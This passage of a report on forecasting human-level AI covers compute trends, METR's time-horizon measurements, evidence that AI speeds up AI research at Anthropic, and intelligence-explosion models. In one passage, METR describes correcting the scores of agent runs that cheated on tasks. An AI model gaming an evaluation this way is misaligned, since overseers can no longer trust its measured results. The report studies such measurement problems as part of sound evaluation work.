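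Forecasting errors have varied with the kind of question. Forecasters have recently and repeatedly underestimated progress in abilities that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Todd blames two mistakes in particular, which were assuming that the faster progress seen since 2024 would slow towards its old rate and misreading test scores. Early in a score curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it seems. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

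Forecasts that AI would replace people in whole jobs have more often been too early, as with Simon and Hinton. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Such cases are few, and some are decades old, so they do not justify pushing today's dates back, but they suggest that one cannot simply apply the speed of progress on tests to jobs.

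The LEAP experts' distribution is already so wide that widening it further would change little. A quarter of their conditional probability falls before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, and they give a 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. But they and their fellow panellists have predicted the measurable steps towards AGI too late, so their probability for the next ten years, which is under 20%, should probably go up. A leader who says "two to three years" could well be right about the date, but a range that narrow leaves no room for the delays that have affected even the better optimistic forecasts. It should have a long tail into the 2030s.

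## Evidence from trends in computing power and in the length of tasks AI can do

Most forecasts of human-level AI within ten years rest on extrapolation. The computing power that companies use to train AI has grown quickly for years, AI has become more capable as it grew, and investors can probably pay for several more years of growth. A newer argument instead extrapolates a trend in what AI can do, measured by the length of the tasks it completes. Either way, the forecast depends on whether the trend continues and how far it has to go before AI counts as human-level.

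### Effective compute

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four- to sixfold), or some 10,000-fold in all.

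Algorithms have also improved, so a newer model needs less computation to match an older one. A common estimate of this gain is threefold a year, though it is much less certain than the figure for training compute. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows by the product of the two gains, about 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, or more than 3,000-fold in three years.

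OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 (2023) beat most high-school students on American college entrance exams. GPT-4 had roughly 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, another increase of that size will take less than five years, but it may not bring as large an improvement.

Epoch AI also combines many test scores into a single capabilities index. The best score rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Training compute grew no faster after that date, so a new training method probably caused most of the speedup. Forecasts based on compute alone can miss speedups like this one, as well as slowdowns.

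Trends in computing power do not show how much computation human-level AI would need. Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* tried to estimate this from the human brain. It assumed the brain performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A person of about thirty has lived for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Other estimates, based on how much data a brain-sized neural network might need, fell between these two. Cotra weighed these estimates together with trends in hardware, algorithms and spending, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040.

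AI training has already passed the lowest anchor without producing human-level AI. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, which is 500 times the lifetime figure. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight. The remaining range is so wide that the choice of anchor largely decides the date, since even at fivefold growth a year, training compute would need 24 years to get from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>. Forecasters still use models built on compute, and Sarma and colleagues report that these models' central estimates now fall in the 2030s. But direct measurements of what AI can do are now more influential.

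### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) after noticing that AI agents usually had the knowledge for each step of a job but had trouble stringing many steps together. The time a task took people predicted well whether a model would succeed at it.

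METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The staff collect self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can score. They hire professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as possible, and average the times of those who succeed. Then they run an AI agent on each task six times and correct the scores of runs in which it cheated. Finally they fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

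chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half, so *H* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and if *b* is 1, it is a quarter of *H*, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and the AI's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The hired professionals start without any knowledge of the project, as a new employee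 would, so somebody familiar with the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 to one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, and to five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. The doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

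In May 2026, the horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which cites METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the updated horizon at about a work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. The work week presumably refers to 50% success, METR's headline measure, so it is not comparable with the May figure.

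### How reliable the measurements are

The growth rate of the horizons is more reliable than their estimated length. Before the November update, METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its 50% horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting a single modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

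These errors have a fairly small effect on forecasts. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% error in the time horizon moves the forecast date by about six weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also bias the results.

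A different statistical problem affects the earlier part of the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 probably came from this easier range, but the growth since then has been on the harder part of the scale. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon went from one hour to more than five in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

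Forecasters who relied on the older, slower trend have been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. By November the horizon had reached about a work week, or 40 hours, which matched the original 80th percentile but was well short of the new guess.

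### Extending the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches any target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Starting from 3.1 hours at 80% success, a work month of 167 hours is 54 times longer. That takes 5.75 doublings, because 2<sup>5.75</sup> is about 54. A work year of 2,000 hours is 645 times longer and takes 9.33 doublings. Counting from May 2026 gives these dates:

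| Doubling time | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 21 months, February 2028 | 34 months, March 2029 |
| 4 months | 23 months, April 2028 | 37 months, June 2029 |
| 7 months | 40 months, September 2029 | 65 months, October 2031 |
| 12 months | 69 months, February 2032 | 112 months, September 2035 |

The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the threshold. Requiring AI to complete a work year instead of a work month makes the target twelve times longer but the wait only 1.6 times longer, whereas tripling the doubling time triples the wait. On recent trends, choosing a year over a month therefore adds one or two years to the forecast, while a return to the pre-2024 rate of growth could delay it by more than that.

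The table assumes steady exponential growth. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the horizon reaches a work month after 18 months and a work year after 25. The doubling times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, at which point the horizon would become infinite and AI could do tasks of any length.

The AI Futures Project's forecast shows how much the predicted date depends on this assumption. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one and moved his median date for it to mid-2028. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months. At a steady rate, it would not reach one year until mid-2029, so the mid-2028 date requires growth to speed up, perhaps because AI increasingly helps to develop its successors.

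METR compared several curves using models released up to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted far better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Doubling times have shortened since then, which could mean that growth is accelerating or that it jumped once to a faster steady rate. In late 2024 companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They had spent little on it before, so they could multiply that spending many times over in a year or two. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and the four-month doubling time could then lengthen even if nothing goes wrong.

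Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can say whether AI is improving exponentially. Each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI ability has equal intervals. Recent progress is a straight line on Epoch AI's index and an exponential on METR's time horizons. The extrapolation requires only that the pattern hold over the next five to ten doublings, not that the intervals be equal. Lewis's point still weakens the reason for expecting the pattern to hold, because nobody knows whether going from week-long to month-long tasks is as hard as going from one-hour to four-hour tasks.

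### Work that a computer cannot score

AI has improved quickly on tests that sceptics used to cite as examples of its failures. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz reported that by November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. AI scores on FrontierMath rose in a similar way.

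Like METR's original tasks, these tests have answers that a computer can check, but it takes longer to judge whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that the three measures on which progress has accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

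Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are much closer to a senior researcher's daily work than fixing a program with a known fault.

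But performance on such tasks is improving. METR rated the best test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none was useful, unless METR's researchers expect more of a useful test than the bar requires. METR has also found exponential trends in several fields outside software, though at very different levels. If judgement follows a similar trend from a lower starting point, that would delay human-level AI but not prevent it. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check, so forecasters will probably have to guess whether judgement is following such a trend for some time.

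Company records give a better idea of the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the real work their staff give to AI. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index.

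A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so it would delay every date in the table by 20 months at a four-month doubling time. A growing gap would delay them more. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend. If that internal horizon doubles only once a year from now on, it will take nearly ten years to go from 12 minutes to a work month.

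Four months is a short period, though. Critics have also pointed out to Naam that some real tasks may be impossible as written. If an AI is bound to fail 15% of tasks because the request makes no sense or a file is missing, it must succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With *b* equal to 1, this alone makes the measured 80% horizon a quarter as long.

Another of OpenAI's figures supports a more favourable reading. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On the curve above, again with *b* equal to 1, this implies that the 50% horizon almost tripled in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months, which is close to METR's trend. An agent that completes nearly half of three-hour tasks but reaches 80% only on 12-minute ones must be failing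 for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context or vague instructions. Progress on real work seems to lag mainly in reliability. A company would need that reliability to run without its engineers, but could manage with less if it kept some of them to check the results.

### Whether any horizon is long enough

Even an AI with a work-year horizon might not be human-level. People run companies for decades, and a career in science differs from a long programming task in more than length. On this view, no finite horizon in the table corresponds to a particular milestone.

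Cotra argues that a fairly short horizon could be enough. Several people cannot usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to divide, and managers nearly always split a year-long one among several people. Most long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, once AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents could plan and divide the work while others carry out the parts, which would let them make progress on projects of any size.

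Cotra expects that dividing long projects among AI agents probably won't fully work. People on a project rely on an unwritten general understanding of it, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But AI agents can keep far more detailed records than people do, because they are cheap to run and don't tire of the work. Agents have already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) from very precise specifications, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Without such a specification, dividing up the work takes the kind of judgement that AIs have so far lacked when designing tests.

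Some tasks may not divide into shorter ones. Cotra gives the example of a mathematician who works on one hard conjecture for a year before finding the key idea. But AI's recent solutions to open problems suggest that an AI can do some tasks that take a person a year without having anything like a year-long horizon.

### Power, chips and money

The price of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing power each year. Together, these account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2), and most of that growth comes from higher spending. If spending keeps rising at this rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend about $43 billion on one three years later.

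Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Developers have made up some of the difference by training for longer, which has increased training compute about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading companies will reach this limit around 2027. Developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their combined share can double about once more, after which their total computing power can grow only as fast as the world's.

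Data centres are also growing more slowly than training runs. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean that the largest site's computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year. Companies that want to keep training compute growing fivefold a year will have to train across several sites at once. The largest sites today use almost a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes.

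In the autumn of 2026, investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off. The PHLX index of chip-company shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Reuters attributed the sharp fall on 5 November to worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but companies keep the chips they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic also have much larger revenues than they did a year ago.

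The effect on AI would be delayed. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so when shares fell, companies had already started most of the large sites due to open before late 2028. They could abandon half-built sites, but they have strong reasons to finish them. A forecast of a one-month horizon by spring 2028 therefore depends mostly on hardware that exists or is under construction, while a forecast of a one-year horizon in 2031 depends on investments that nobody has made yet.

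If spending on training stopped rising, better chips would still add 49% a year and better algorithms perhaps threefold, so effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Measured in doublings, that is a little over half the present rate. If growth in the time horizon slowed in proportion, the horizon would double about every seven months instead of every four. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

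Even so, the trend would have to slow much more to delay a one-year horizon beyond the next decade. METR's measure would stay below 2,000 hours at 80% success until the end of 2036 only if its doubling time averaged almost 14 months, about twice the long-run average since 2019. If the starting point is the 12 minutes inside OpenAI, the doubling time would have to average a little over nine months. Benchmark progress has not been that slow over any long period since 2019, but there is less than a year of data on real work inside companies.

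## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so forecasts that extend past trends may be wrong to assume that the drivers of progress will keep working at about the same pace. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much this use of AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, and several forecasters brought their dates forward within days.

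### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems, as they get better at research, add to the workforce that improves AI, and the larger workforce then produces better systems. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop keeps speeding up AI progress.

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be research effort. Then

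growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E* / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *k* is a constant, and *β* describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Effort also depends on how good the AI is. If *E* rises in proportion to *A*<sup>*ε*</sup>, then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*<sup>*ε* − *β*</sup>

Growth accelerates only if *ε* is larger than *β*, so that each improvement brings more extra effort than the next one requires.

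Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one twice as hard (*β* = 1). If each doubling also multiplies effort by 2.5, the second takes 12 × 2 / 2.5 = 9.6 months, the third takes 7.7 months, and the first five take 40 months altogether. If each doubling multiplies effort by 1.6 instead, the second takes 15 months, the third takes 19 months, and the first five take 98 months altogether.

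AI speeds up research in both cases. With no extra effort, the second doubling would have taken 24 months. Evidence that AI is helping today therefore does not show that growth will accelerate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow, which "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

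### Why doubling researchers' output does not double progress

AI research requires both labour, from people or AI, and computing power to run experiments. A researcher with twice as many ideas still has to test them on the same chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, software progress becomes 2<sup>0.55</sup> = 1.46 times as fast.

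Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because much of the overall progress comes from larger training runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, algorithms supply about 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Speeding up algorithmic progress by 46% would then speed up overall progress by only about 19%. On the same figures, doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times the labour.

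*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar number by a slightly different route. For overall progress to double without faster growth in training compute, software progress must become perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so sustaining the new pace for several months takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is that the total increase needed at present is tenfold. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people never get ten times as much done.

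These formulas assume that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce compute, which may be wrong. If the two are poor substitutes, effort might follow 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute), with both inputs starting at 1. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labour then gives only 1.8 times the effort, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour and compute can replace each other. In the baseline analysis they are strong substitutes, so limited compute need not hold back the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. But the conclusion changes if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, which need a lot of compute however clever the researchers are. The data also end before AI did much of the research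 labour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

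The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely it tracks wider ability.

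The interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only METR's way of analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

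METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making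 models more capable.

There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Its result surprised the people closest to the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

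Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed.

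### Other explanations for the acceleration

A bigger model could produce a sudden jump in scores without any change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its largest model family, Mythos. The unreleased models that METR could include make a single jump less plausible, because they continue the steeper line. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope, and found that the data fit well with a slope 1.63 times the old one, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one than a change of slope alone would imply.

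The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more troublesome explanation in a reply to METR's report, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and the blogger asks why that isn't the same speed-up from the same cause, a year later.

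METR seems to argue that new training methods started the acceleration and that AI now sustains it. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI attributes the industry's acceleration to reasoning models too. So a faster pace can evidently last without much help from AI. METR may have good evidence that Anthropic's case is different, but it is redacted.

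Tadepalli accepts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive but questions how much of the acceleration this explains. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. If labour and experimental compute both tripled, software progress would also triple by the formula above. The extra labour alone would have made progress only 1.8 times as fast, accounting for about 40% of the increase. Correcting for the added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because compute for experiments is separate from compute for training a finished model.

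How long the acceleration can last depends partly on whether it came from labour or compute. Davidson argues that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace through labour alone. That would refute the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, but not the view that compute will limit progress later. If Anthropic was also adding compute for experiments, even the strictest views could still be right, but the limited supply of chips would stop a company from doing this for long.

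The public evidence supports an acceleration of 1.4 to 2 times at Anthropic, but METR's figure of 80% for AI's share has much weaker support. It is a guess by well-informed people, and two reasonable alternatives would lower it.

### Self-reported and measured productivity

Doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times the labour, so AI should have transformed the working lives of Anthropic's researchers, and they say it has. Cotra reports that staff informally estimate the gain from internal models at about twelvefold. In an internal survey in April 2026, the average answer was fourfold, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier.

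People are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the wording of the question behind the fourfold figure or saying how long people spent answering. In an experiment earlier in 2026, METR found that AI sped programmers up by only 4–20%, but it believed this was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

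The forecasters at the AI Futures Project use the surveys mainly for the trend in reported gains. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the reported gains are too high but their growth rate is right. This is a sensible use of a biased measure, provided that the bias is not growing. It could be growing, because staff may pick up their colleagues' enthusiasm and may not want to seem slow to adopt AI.

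In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The difference is large for two models from the same company, but it comes from a pilot with a single task whose result a computer can measure.

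OpenAI reports that its agents have an average success rate of 46% on two- to four-hour research tasks, but the rate varies widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

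Success rates can give a rough idea of productivity gains. Suppose every task takes a person three hours, and the person spends half an hour checking each of the agent's attempts and redoes the failures. With a 23% success rate, as in March, the average task takes 2.8 hours of human time, a speed-up of only 7%. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 42%. The speed-up would be 2.7-fold for training-run checks and 9% for the code that runs finished models. On these assumptions, agents went from nearly useless to quite useful in seven months, but the gain is still far below tenfold.

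For researchers to be twelve times as productive, the work that AI does not speed up can take no more than a twelfth of their original hours. OpenAI's uneven results make a gain that large hard to believe there, though an agent that cannot finish a job alone may still help a person finish it sooner. Anthropic's strongest internal models may also be better than OpenAI's. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.4 times, its researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive, which is easier to reconcile with the other evidence.

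When OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, its *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as the amount of code written or the number of experiments run. People still chose research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Choosing experiments

If compute for experiments is scarce, who chooses the experiments matters a great deal. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others do from two has in effect doubled their compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill at choosing experiments, which researchers call taste, in *TasteVal*.

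Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same rules and with the same AI coder. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

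Human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Models' final scores relative to the experts' show no such acceleration. Regardless of how much computing time the models used, these relative scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. The two trends can differ because scores usually rise quickly at first and slowly later, so a slightly better researcher might reach the experts' final score many hours sooner without ending up far above it. The three-month doubling time is the right figure for a company that wants the same results with fewer chips, but it overstates how fast the best achievable results are improving.

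Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% only tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known method structurally. These problems may not require new ideas, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI could produce them.

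The models' judgement was weaker in less tidy conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, because real research often does not come with one. The efficiency of both models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The people who made the best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a chance improvement for a real one.

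TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the most valuable part of research judgement. Other evidence suggests that AI still falls short there. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. People at Anthropic also told METR's staff that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

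### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project combines evidence of this kind in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The project first estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to reach the programming milestone, the Automated Coder, and then simulates the growth of effective compute as AI gradually speeds up the research. Once AI has automated coding, the pace of research depends heavily on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. The project runs the simulation many times with different assumptions to get a distribution of dates.

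Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to set the requirement for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. Because nobody knows which horizon is long enough, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other methods in August, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the one based on programmer speedup, and also published a simplified version of it.

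In the simplified version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so a speed-up of 1 (no help) counts as zero. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

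TasteVal shows that the later part of the simulation is sensitive to how fast taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own growth rate for taste into the model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better taste alone could sustain an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that taste improves as fast in a company's large experiments as on a single chip.

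### Four forecasts in twelve months

*AI 2027* made 2027 the most famous date in the debate, but by the end of 2025 its authors expected to wait considerably longer. They have since changed their minds three times, always towards earlier dates:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
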